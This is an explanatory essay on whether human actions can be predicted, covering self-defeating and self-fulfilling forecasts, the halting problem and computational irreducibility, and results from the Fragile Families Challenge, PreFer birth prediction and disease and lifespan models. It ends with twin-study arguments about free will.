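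Ismael's box shows why the code matters. If an electrician swaps the labels on the two buttons and leaves the wiring alone, pressing the button marked "green" now lights the green bulb, and every announcement comes true. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows nothing about freedom. The box has no freedom, and the predictor fails because the laws do not allow the combination it has to produce. His account is the most convincing for the box, and most of what Rummens and Cuypers say is compatible with it.

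### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The equation P = 1 − P has a solution, one half, but the predictor could not use it because it had to choose red or green. A forecaster who can announce a probability can use it. Suppose a contrary woman hears that she will go to a party with probability q, and then goes with probability 1 − q. The forecast is correct if q = 1 − q, so the forecaster should say 50 per cent. Over many such parties she will go to about half, but the forecast gives no hint about whether she will go to this one.

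Suppose a less contrary man would go with probability 0.9 if told that he certainly wouldn't, and with probability 0.6 if told that he certainly would. If his probability of going falls linearly as the forecast probability q rises, it is 0.9 − 0.3q. The forecast is correct when this equals q, which gives q = 0.9/1.3, or about 69 per cent. The table adds a more contrary person, who goes if the forecast is below 50 per cent and stays at home otherwise.

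| Forecast the person hears | Contrary woman goes | Less contrary man goes | Awkward person goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| 69% | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

No forecast is correct for the awkward person, whose response jumps straight from 100 per cent to 0. Syrakos makes a similar point about people who are told probabilities. Someone who always chooses the option with the lowest forecast probability will discredit the forecast, although this takes many trials instead of one.

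In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing separately about elections, used this kind of reasoning to show that public forecasts can be correct even when the public reacts to them. Let f(q) be the result if the forecaster publishes q, where both are shares between 0 and 1. A correct forecast is a value of q for which f(q) = q. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, a graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line f(q) = q and ends on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

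For example, suppose 52 per cent of voters privately intend to vote for candidate A, but some of them like to help an underdog. For each percentage point by which the published forecast puts A above 50, A loses 1.5 points. If a pollster publishes 52, A will get 52 − 3, or 49 per cent, and lose. If the pollster publishes 50.8 instead, A will get 52 − 1.2, or 50.8 per cent, and win, as forecast.

Ismael mentions elections and the stock market as cases where predictions often change what they predict. A forecaster in these cases has to know how people would respond to each possible forecast, which is much harder to find out than what they currently intend. Their response also has to vary with the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose candidate A would get 52 per cent of the vote, but 5 per cent of the electorate would abandon A if the forecast were above 50. A would then get 47 per cent after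 any forecast above 50 and 52 per cent after any other, so no published forecast could be correct.

There can also be more than one correct forecast. Depositors who hear that a bank will fail may withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail, but if they hear that it is safe, they may leave their money there, and it survives. A forecaster who knows this can make either forecast come true, and so is partly deciding what will happen. Ismael gives a pure example, in which someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, and whatever it displays is correct.

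Announcing probabilities doesn't solve the problem for Laplace's intelligence, though. Suppose the contrary woman decides using a random number between 0 and 1, and goes to the party if it is below 1 − q, where q is the announced probability that she will go. A forecaster who doesn't know the number can correctly say 50 per cent. The intelligence knows that the number is, say, 0.3. If it announces that she will certainly go, then 1 − q is 0 and she stays at home. If it announces that she certainly won't, then 1 − q is 1 and she goes. It knows what would follow from each announcement, but neither would be true.

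### The halting problem

Gijsbers, whose argument Takács sets out in detail, traces the paradox to a theorem about computers that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. Some programs eventually stop, while others run for ever. Turing showed that no program can correctly predict which will happen for every program and input.

The proof builds a counterpredictive program. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker. A programmer then uses it inside a new program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input and does the following:

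1. It runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If the checker's result is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the checker's result is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.

Now the programmer gives Contrary its own text as input. If the checker's result is "stops", Contrary runs for ever, and if the result is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it was not perfect. Contrary works like Ismael's box, with stopping and looping in place of red and green.

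Gijsbers argues that prediction can fail even if the predictor announces nothing. Any predictor needs a method for getting from the present state and the laws to an answer. If the world contains a device that can run the same method and do the opposite of what it predicts, the method fails, whoever uses it. Gijsbers therefore concludes that even an outside observer with complete knowledge of a deterministic world may be unable to predict everything in it. Takács agrees, and mentions Rummens's 2024 reply that the result is formal and has no bearing on physical agents such as people.

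The argument shows that no single method can predict everything, but each device defeats only the method it copies. Someone with a different method might notice that the device is stuck in a calculation about itself and correctly predict that neither bulb will light at noon. So there need not be any one event that every outside predictor would get wrong.

Syrakos also objects that the halting problem is about whether something will ever happen, with no time limit. Anyone can find out what a program will be doing after a trillion steps by running it for that many steps. He gives the example of an immortal man who may or may not take up smoking. Simulating his next 50 or even 1,000 years might show that he doesn't, but that wouldn't settle whether he ever will. Real people die, so a simulation of a real man would only have to run until his death.

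### Can people foresee their own decisions?

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a version of Turing's argument that has a time limit. He treats a decision-maker as a program that takes a question and answers yes or no, and he counts no answer by a certain time as a no. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, so that the argument covers people too.

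Suppose someone has a general method that can work out any decision-maker's answer to any question within the time limit. They could use it to fill in a table like this one, which would go on for ever in both directions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decision-maker 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decision-maker 3 | no | no | **no** |

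A new decision-maker could reverse the answers on the diagonal, answering no, no, yes. It would differ from decision-maker 1 on question 1, from decision-maker 2 on question 2, and so on down the table, so it can't be in the table. But if the general method always finished within the time limit, the new decision-maker could use the method, reverse the answer and still finish in time, so it would have to be in the table. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision itself.

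Lloyd concludes that people can't in general know what they will decide without a process at least as laborious as deciding. Ismael finds this a peculiar explanation of why people can't foresee their decisions. Someone who could quickly simulate their own decision could look at the result and then do the opposite, so a faster computer would not help. Ismael's objection seems right for anyone who is free to react to the result. Lloyd's theorem is more relevant to predictors who keep their results to themselves, but it has less force there than his summary suggests.

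The theorem concerns the number of steps in a calculation, and a faster machine can do more steps per second. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain fast enough to reach each decision before the brain does. His theorem also allows quick predictions of most decisions, or of all one particular person's decisions. It rules out only a method that is quick for every possible decision-maker on every question.

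Syrakos argues that a computer can't predict its own complete state, even if nothing reacts to the prediction. If it could do so at twice the speed of events, then after 5 seconds it would have computed its state at 10 seconds. That state would include the prediction it had made by then, of its state at 20 seconds, which would in turn include a prediction of its state at 40 seconds, and so on. The computer would therefore have its entire future after 5 seconds, and this wouldn't fit in a limited memory unless the computer was doing nothing. The argument applies only to predicting every detail of the computer's memory, so a phone can still correctly display that its alarm will ring at seven.

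### Systems with no shortcut

Astronomers can work out where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it through every day in between, because a formula takes them almost straight to the answer. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems have no such shortcut, and calls them computationally irreducible. He says that even with complete information, nobody can find out what such a system will do without going through almost as many steps as the system itself.

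One of his examples, known as rule 30, uses a row of cells that are black (1) or white (0). At each step, every cell looks at itself and its two neighbours. It becomes black if its left neighbour is black or if at least one of the other two cells is black, but not if both of these are true. Starting from a single black cell, the first few rows are:

- 1
- 111
- 11001
- 1101111
- 110010001

The middle cell's values begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the later ones look like coin tosses. There seems to be no way to find its colour at step 1,000 much faster than by working through the earlier steps.

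This is a different obstacle from chaos. The rule 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, but it has a shortcut. If x is written as sin²θ, each step doubles θ, so multiplying the starting θ by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gives its value at step 1,000. A forecaster using that rule lacks only a precise enough starting value, whereas a forecaster using rule 30 knows the start exactly and still has to compute each step.

Wolfram strongly suspects that the brain's overall behaviour is irreducible in this sense, but this is a conjecture. Krumm and Müller note in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021) that his book doesn't define irreducibility exactly. The mathematicians Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that, roughly, a process is irreducible if any efficient way to compute the result of step n must also compute the results of all earlier steps. Krumm and Müller say it isn't clear how many processes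 meet that definition.

### What the computing arguments leave open

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. If a finite machine runs by fixed rules with no outside input, we can always find out whether it will stop by running it for long enough. A machine with ten on-off switches has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, so after 1,024 steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same loop for ever. The same reasoning applies to a brain that is a finite deterministic system cut off from the world, though the number of states would be enormous. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ or so synapses were a single switch, there would be 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ states.

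Simulating one morning would be far easier than checking every state. Krumm and Müller imagine a cook, John, who can make thousands of breakfasts and chooses according to his mood. One night, researchers scan him and his flat in perfect detail. They put the data in a computer, lock it in a safe, and let it simulate what he does through breakfast. If physics is deterministic and a computer can reproduce it exactly, the result will match John's breakfast, and he can't defy it because he doesn't know what it is. If the simulation is slow, it may not finish until the afternoon. The result would still be accurate, but it would come too late to be a useful forecast.

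Irreducibility limits exact prediction, but even an irreducible system can be predictable in some respects. Wolfram points out that it takes very little work to tell whether a cell in the rule 30 pattern could be black. Black can spread by only one cell per step, so at step 1,000 every cell more than 1,000 places from the start is white.

Rough forecasts of people can be just as easy. Lloyd used to have lunch with his wife at a restaurant called Josie's in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife always knew that he would, because she had seen him order lunch before. She didn't need to simulate his brain. If she had told him her prediction, he might have ordered something else.

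## How well can the course of a life be predicted today?

Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch because she had watched him order it before, and the meal was only minutes away. Predicting the course of a life usually means predicting what will happen to strangers several years from now. In 2017 researchers set up a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how well anyone could do this. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

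The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, questioned teachers, visited homes and tested the children. The contest's entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken job training.

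The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than from guessing the average for every family.

The organisers had also asked an expert to choose four variables for a simple regression. Three were the mother's ethnic group, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome at age 9, or the closest available measure of it. This regression was only slightly less accurate than the winning entries and more accurate than many of the others.

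The teams used very different methods, but their predictions differed less from one another than the best one differed from the truth. The predictions also tended to be wrong for the same families, such as those of children with unusually good or bad grades. This suggests that the data limited the predictions more than the choice of method did.

### Why predictions about a child go wrong

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed, and worked out an exact way to divide the prediction error into parts.

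Take all the children who look identical in the data, because they have the same value on every variable. Nothing in the data tells them apart, so the best prediction for each is the group's average. A prediction can miss because the child differs from that average, which is irreducible error, or because the model has the average wrong, which is learning error. When we average the squared errors over everyone, the two parts add up:

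prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Suppose four children look identical in the data and have grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, where 4.0 is the best possible. Their mean is 3.0, and the average squared difference from it is 0.625. A model that predicts 2.8 for all four has an average squared error of 0.665. The extra 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the difference between the prediction and the mean. A better model could remove the 0.04, but only new information that distinguishes the children could reduce the 0.625.

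For the interviews, the team chose many children whose grades were much better or worse than the contest's best model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, with married parents in steady jobs. After the age-9 survey, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. A boy called Charles went to school online and usually did well, working in the dining room where his parents could see him. In the term the survey happened to cover, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. A forecaster with data up to age 9 could not have known that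 Bella's father would die or that Charles would move to the basement.

In other cases the relevant facts existed by age 9, but the survey missed them or recorded them crudely. When Lola was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. The model predicted that Lola's average would be 3.04, but it was 3.75. Hennessey had a violent relationship with her mother, but the worst answer on the survey form was "not very close", which grouped her with children whose troubles were probably much milder.

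People tell such stories knowing how things turned out, which makes the explanations look stronger than they are. Plenty of children lose a parent and keep up their grades, so a forecaster who had known about Bella's father might still have made the wrong prediction about her. But the interviews do make it less likely that asking a few more questions would help much. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because what mattered in one family was often absent from the next.

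Asking many more questions also has a drawback. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost every child would have a unique combination, so a model would have to estimate the average outcome for each combination from children who are only similar. Adding variables therefore reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error. Data on more children would reduce only the learning error.

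### Almost 500 outcomes

The contest's organisers might have picked six unusually difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested this possibility by using data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes for the families when the child was 15, from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the best one on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a lucky fit could not inflate the result.

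The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. The researchers also compared each chosen model with a regression on one variable, which a computer had picked automatically for its correlation with the outcome. The median gain in R² over this very simple model was 0.01. These are some of the more predictable outcomes:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² from one variable |
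|---|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Child has an asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Child gets free or cheap school lunches | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The best complicated model predicted height at 15 no better than a simple model with two variables. With only the child's sex, which matters because boys are usually taller by 15, the simple model had an R² of 0.33. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height at 9 relative to other children, the R² rose to 0.62, the same as the best complicated model's. Children who are tall for their age at 9 are usually still tall for their age at 15.

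Household income is predicted well, probably for a similar reason. One variable predicted it as well as the best of thousands of models did, and that variable was most likely an earlier measure of income, since well-paid parents tend to remain well paid. Weather forecasters test more elaborate forecasts against persistence, the assumption that tomorrow will be like today, and much of the success in the table appears to come from the same assumption.

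Parents were easier to predict than teenagers, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. This was true even for outcomes the study had also measured at earlier ages, perhaps because adults' lives are more settled. Scales that combine several answers had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, because chance variation in single answers partly cancels out.

These results come from 2,121 families, and six years is a long time in adolescence. But adult outcomes may also be hard to predict. *Rags or Riches?* predicts them from early-life circumstances in the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and South Korea, with R² values that reach 0.35 but are often much lower.

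### Who will have a baby?

Two thousand families is a small sample when there are thousands of variables for each. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes PreFer, a contest that used records on the whole population of the Netherlands. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023.

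All the data were from 2020 or earlier. One version of the task used government registers covering the taxes, jobs, education, homes and relatives of about 6 million people. The other used a long-running survey about health, values, relationships and plans. Only 1,382 survey participants had known outcomes, and the researchers kept 395 of these for testing.

In the registers, 15 per cent of people had a child in those three years. A model that always predicted "no child" would be right 85 per cent of the time and would be useless. The contest therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of people picked by the model who did have a child, with recall, the share of people who had a child whom the model picked:

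F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model scores badly if either its precision or its recall is low. The best register model had a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 64 per cent, which gives a score of 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / 1.19, or 0.59. Among 1,000 people, of whom 150 would have a child, the model would predict a child for about 175. About 96 of those would have one, and the model would miss the other 54 parents.

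| Prediction | F1, registers | F1, survey |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, partner, children and education | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have a child | not recorded | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The survey scored higher partly because more of the people in it had children (22 per cent), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Its score is also imprecise because it is based on only 395 people. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for the difference in birth rates, the survey's score fell to 0.63. But when they tested the best models from both versions on the same people, the register model was still less accurate.

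The survey was especially useful because it asked people whether and when they meant to have a child. Predictions based on these answers alone scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the entries that used the survey did better. Two strong models became much worse when the researchers removed these answers. The best forecasts of who would become a parent therefore relied heavily on people's stated intentions.

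More data of the same kind would probably not help much. The register model hardly improved after training on about 100,000 people, although data on 4 million were available. Combining the best models in various ways did not raise the score either, and the top five register models all missed the same 21 per cent of new parents.

One team in the register contest used life2vec, a neural network that Danish researchers developed for life histories. It treats the events in a person's records rather like words in a text. Another team turned people's records into ordinary language and trained a large language model on them. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning set of decision trees, a much older method. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) also train a language model on life events written out as text, and suggest that conventional methods may do badly because they discard the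 order of events. In PreFer, though, models designed to use that order had no advantage.

### How much is chance?

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a model could do if chance in human reproduction were the only obstacle. They took the ages, partnerships and intentions of 1,231 women in the survey and drew on these repeatedly to create a simulated population. Then they followed these steps:

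1. Everyone with a partner who intends to have a child within three years starts trying at once and never changes their mind. The computer gives them a level of fertility at random, based on medical data, and decides at random in which month, if any, they conceive.
2. The computer decides at random whether each pregnancy leads to a birth, at a rate that depends on age.
3. Nobody else has a child, apart from some people with partners whose contraception fails, whom the computer also chooses at random.
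4. A simple statistical model learns to predict births from age, partnership and intention.

Nothing else affects births in this simulated world, so the model's remaining errors come from the random choices. Its F1 score for the survey was 0.94 when failed contraception caused 1 per cent of births and 0.86 when it caused 17 per cent, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.

Chance can limit a forecast of whether a couple will have a child within three years, even when the forecaster knows their plans. A hypothetical couple who start trying at the beginning of the three years have about 27 months in which a conception would lead to a birth before the end. If their chance of conceiving is 5 per cent each month, their chance of doing so in time is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75 per cent, ignoring miscarriage. About a quarter of such couples would therefore have no child by the deadline.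 With a monthly chance of 20 per cent, over 99 per cent would conceive in time, so month-to-month luck would make little difference to the forecast.

The best survey model scored 0.76, well below the ceiling. Some of that gap must come from missing information and imperfect methods, and some from kinds of luck that the simulation leaves out, such as break-ups, lost jobs and changes of mind. A realistic ceiling is therefore probably lower. But the simulation also treats as chance some things that a forecaster could find out. Fertility, for example, depends partly on genes and on exposure to harmful substances, and medical tests could provide some information about both.

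Sivak and colleagues accept this, but point out that a much better forecast would need data that nobody is likely to have, such as what happens in individual cells in a particular month. Their ceiling is good evidence that chance limits predictions made from realistic data, but it doesn't show that a conception lacks earlier causes.

### Do low scores show that lives are unpredictable?

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the Fragile Families Challenge does not support the conclusion that human lives are inherently unpredictable. That conclusion would follow only if the entrants had enough data, and varied enough methods, to come close to the best possible prediction. The low scores would also have to come from randomness in the outcomes, not from missing or badly measured variables.

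The 160 teams tried a wide range of methods, but 4,242 families are few compared with 12,942 variables, and the interviews found important facts that the survey had missed. The study also concentrated on poorer families in cities, whose lives are less secure than average, and 15 is a volatile age. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention a study of people in their forties that predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53, but predicted total income and employment poorly.

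PreFer resolves the objection about sample size, at least for births, but not the one about missing variables, because the entrants had no health records or genetic data.

Yan and Rahal (2024) go further in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* and argue that nobody can know where the limit is. Better data and methods could in principle remove error that comes from ignorance (epistemic error), but not error that comes from true randomness (aleatoric error). A prediction contest measures the two together, so a low score shows only how hard an outcome is to predict with the information available.

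Yan and Rahal therefore object to calling everything that current data can't explain "irreducible". Lundberg and colleagues use the word for whatever the chosen variables don't explain, so for them the effect of the death of Bella's father is irreducible. For Yan and Rahal it might be reducible, because somebody with the right medical information might have foreseen the death. The disagreement is mostly about a word. Here "irreducible error" has the meaning Lundberg and colleagues give it, so it always depends on a particular set of information.

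Yan and Rahal are right that no contest can prove that a life is random. But a forecaster could use the same argument to excuse any failure, by blaming information that nobody has yet collected. Yan and Rahal also write that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future". That is possible, but results published since then give it little support. They pointed to official records and generative AI as promising new tools, but PreFer's entrants had only moderate success with official records, and the language model did no better than older methods.

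### Where prediction does better

Forecasts are easier over short periods. Yan and Rahal point out that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. It is also easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when. Cantrell and colleagues note that social services often make predictions only weeks or months ahead, which leaves less time for an event like the death of a parent to change the outcome. Their own six-year forecasts may therefore understate what such models can do.

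Illness is one of the more predictable parts of a life. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in the UK Biobank. It works like a small language model, but it predicts a person's next diagnosis, and when it will come, instead of the next word. It covers more than 1,000 diseases, and the team also tested it on data from 1.9 million Danes.

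Such forecasts are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a person who develops a disease than to someone of similar age and the same sex who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases and still scored 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It scored 0.97 for death as the next event, but next-event predictions are often made after an acute illness, when the danger is already obvious.

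A single blood test that doctors already use predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did. As with height, one relevant measurement can predict an outcome better than a long record of other information.

Shmatko and colleagues then used Delphi-2M to simulate the later lives of about 63,000 people from the age of 60. The simulated rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones, but most of the diagnoses simulated for individuals were wrong. In the first year, 17 per cent of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for a forecast from age and sex alone. After 20 years, the figure was below 14 per cent.

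The contrast between group differences and individual predictions is even sharper for lifespan. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) linked the 1940 American census to death records for 121,000 men born in 1910. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only an elementary education. Yet the best combination of models, using education, income, race, occupation, marital status and other census details, explained only 1.3% of the variation in age at death (R² = 0.013). Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, while the men died at ages from 64 to 95.

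A large gap between groups can be little help in predicting how long an individual will live. As a simplified example, suppose two equally large groups have average lifespans three years apart, and lifespans within each have a standard deviation of 8 years. Each group's average is 1.5 years from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 1.5², or 2.25, while the variance within them is 8², or 64. Knowing someone's group therefore explains 2.25/66.25, or about 3 per cent, of the variation in lifespan. If lifespans in each group followed a bell curve, a person picked at random from the longer-lived group would live longer than one picked from the other group only about 60 per cent of the time.

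The census described these men at 29 or 30, so we wouldn't expect it to predict their later health. Richer data help somewhat. *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity* (Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues, 2026) used more than 150 predictors from a long-running American survey, including health history, habits and finances. Its 12 models were fairly good at distinguishing people at higher risk from people at lower risk, but they left most of the variation in individual lifespans unexplained. The machine learning models were about as accurate as the traditional statistical ones.

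Much better forecasts of death have been reported, but they often rely heavily on age. Breen and Seltzer point out that a model covering people of different ages can do moderately well just by predicting that older people will die sooner. Life2vec's best-known result, a prediction of early deaths in Denmark, was about 78 per cent accurate, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. Breen and Seltzer cite a corrected score of 0.41, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and call this a modest ability to identify the people who die.

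### Language models that imitate individuals

Some researchers now try to simulate a particular person by giving a language model that person's interviews or past survey answers and asking it to answer new questions as the person would. People don't always give the same answers twice, so a common score divides the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers two weeks later and the model gets 68 per cent right, its score is 0.85.

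*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study whose simulations scored 0.83 on this measure for a general survey of attitudes when they used interviews alone, and 0.86 when survey answers were added. A model given only facts such as age and sex scored 0.74, so most of the simulations' success came from information about what sort of person was answering. They scored only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

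*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports similar results for a dataset with more than 500 answers from each person. The simulated people gave the same answers as the real people 71.7 per cent of the time, which is about 88 per cent of the rate at which real people repeated their own earlier answers. But the simulations reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

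Predictions can also be accurate on average without capturing the individual, because most people are fairly near the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from text those people had written. Many of the models had low average errors because they stayed close to what people in general would answer. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, for some traits. It is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

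In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) used the same Dutch survey as PreFer. They built simulated people from participants' answers before 2023 and compared the simulated answers with the same participants' later ones. The simulations improved predictions of how answers were spread across the group, but remained limited at predicting individuals' answers. They worked best for people with common patterns of answers and worst for rare or subjective responses. Unusual children were also the hardest to predict in the Fragile Families Challenge.

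### What a probability says about one person

Suppose a 32-year-old Dutch woman had a partner and a small child at the end of 2020. What was the probability that she would have another child in the next three years? PreFer's data allow several answers:

- Among all residents aged 18 to 45, 15 per cent had a child.
- If the best register model picked her, she belongs to a group in which 55 per cent did.
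- If she had told the survey that she didn't expect another child, she belongs to a group of 337 women with partners who had given that answer, of whom 12, or 3.6 per cent, had one anyway.

She could belong to all three groups at once. Each figure is correct for its group, but they give very different impressions of her. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and the probability of an event depends on which group we choose.

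The narrowest group, in this case women whom the register model would pick and who also expected no more children, may have only a handful of members in the survey, so its birth rate would be a poor guide. If we kept adding facts about her, such as her health, her savings and her sister's new baby, she would soon be the only member of the group, and its rate would depend entirely on her own outcome, which nobody knows yet.

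Every forecaster therefore has to ignore some differences between people, and two sensible forecasters can ignore different ones. This is also true of computer models. In PreFer, one top model correctly predicted the outcomes of some people whom another got wrong, although the two models' overall scores were nearly the same.

Even the right probability for a group can leave a lot of uncertainty about its members. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) sets out the standard result for events that either happen or don't. If a share r of the people with the same data experience the event, the best possible forecast for all of them is r, and its average squared error is:

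irreducible error = r × (1 − r)

For the register model's group, this is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, almost the same as the error of a forecast for a coin toss. For the women who expected no more children, it is 0.036 × 0.964, or about 0.035. A woman's own answer to the survey question would reduce the uncertainty about her far more than her selection by the register model.

One woman's behaviour can't prove a forecast of 55 per cent wrong, because the forecast allows for both outcomes. Researchers can only check it against many people in the same group. If the forecast is right, about 55 in every 100 of them will have a child. If the world is deterministic, a complete description of everything that could affect her would put her probability at either 0 or 100 per cent. The register model's 55 per cent would still be correct, because it describes how often people with similar records have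 a child.

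## Does being unpredictable make a person free?

Even the best forecasts of births and school grades are wrong about many people, and some find such failures reassuring. If nobody could have predicted what someone did, they think, the person must have done it freely. That inference takes two steps:

1. Nobody could have predicted the action, so earlier causes did not fix it.
2. Earlier causes did not fix the action, so the person did it freely.

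A blog post at Econlib (2009) argues that if researchers could fully account for people's choices from their genes and measured surroundings, most people would count that as evidence for determinism, so failure to do so must count as evidence against it. The logic is sound, but the evidence may be very weak. Suppose someone thinks determinism is as likely as not, and that researchers had a one in a thousand chance of succeeding by now if determinism is true and no chance if it is false. The researchers' failure should then lower this person's probability of determinism from 50 per cent to about 49.97 per cent, because failure was almost certain either way.

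### Free will as what twin studies leave over

The Econlib post also argues that if free will affects behaviour, twin studies must count its effects as part of the nonshared environment, which is whatever makes identical twins raised together differ. Turkheimer formally proposed a similar idea in *Genetics and human agency* (2011). In *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency* (2025), the psychologist Damien Morris attacks the proposal and quotes its central claim: "The nonshared environment, in a phrase, is free will."

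Turkheimer wanted to preserve the common-sense view that people are more responsible for a life of crime than for being short. He didn't think heritability could do this, since it differs between populations. He proposed ranking traits by how much identical twins differ:

agency = 1 − (correlation between identical twins)

By this ranking, people have more control over their weight than their height, and more over their personality than their intelligence. Turkheimer called this an embodied free will, "tethered to biology", and did not mean that a soul intervenes in physics. He did not count measurement error, or differences that researchers had traced to specific experiences, as free will.

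The proposal has some appeal, because when two people with the same genes and home take different paths, it is natural to think that each made something of their own life. In an editorial also called *Genetics and Human Agency* (2019), Turkheimer describes a suggestion by the psychologist Gena Gorlin that some of the nonshared variation comes from people taking responsibility for how their lives go. The psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden adopted a more cautious version in her book *The Genetic Lottery* (2021). She treats the nonshared environment as an upper limit on agency, because twins also differ through developmental noise, which nobody chooses.

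Morris calls the general idea "free-will-by-subtraction", because it takes away the known causes of behaviour and credits the person with the rest. He objects that the remainder includes a lot of bad luck. If lightning damages one twin's brain, her test scores will fall below her sister's, and the gap will count towards agency unless the study recorded the strike. The ranking also has strange results. By Morris's reading of Turkheimer's table, the figure is 0.5 for sexual orientation and 0.4 for criminality, so people would have more control over whom they find attractive than over whether they break the law.

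The measure also leaves out agency that twins exercise in the same way. Suppose that in some town half of all pairs of identical twins smoke, and half of those pairs think hard about the risks and quit together. The twins in every pair would still match perfectly, so the formula would put their agency over smoking at zero. And since the figure describes variation in a population, it can't show how much control any one person had, which is what a court or a friend would want to know when deciding whether to blame them.

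### How better measurement would shrink freedom

Subtraction has an even odder consequence. In this invented example, identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some trait, and researchers gradually learn more about why they differ.

| What researchers have accounted for | Share left for agency |
|---|---|
| Genes and shared home | 50% |
| Also measurement error | 30% |
| Also recorded differences in parenting, friends and school | 28% |
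| Also small daily experiences, from wearable devices | 18% |
| Also chance differences in brain wiring, from scans | 10% |

The twins are the same people in every row, and they may have made all their important choices before the first study began. But anyone who takes the last column literally must accept that a discovery in 2050 made a decision in 2020 less free.

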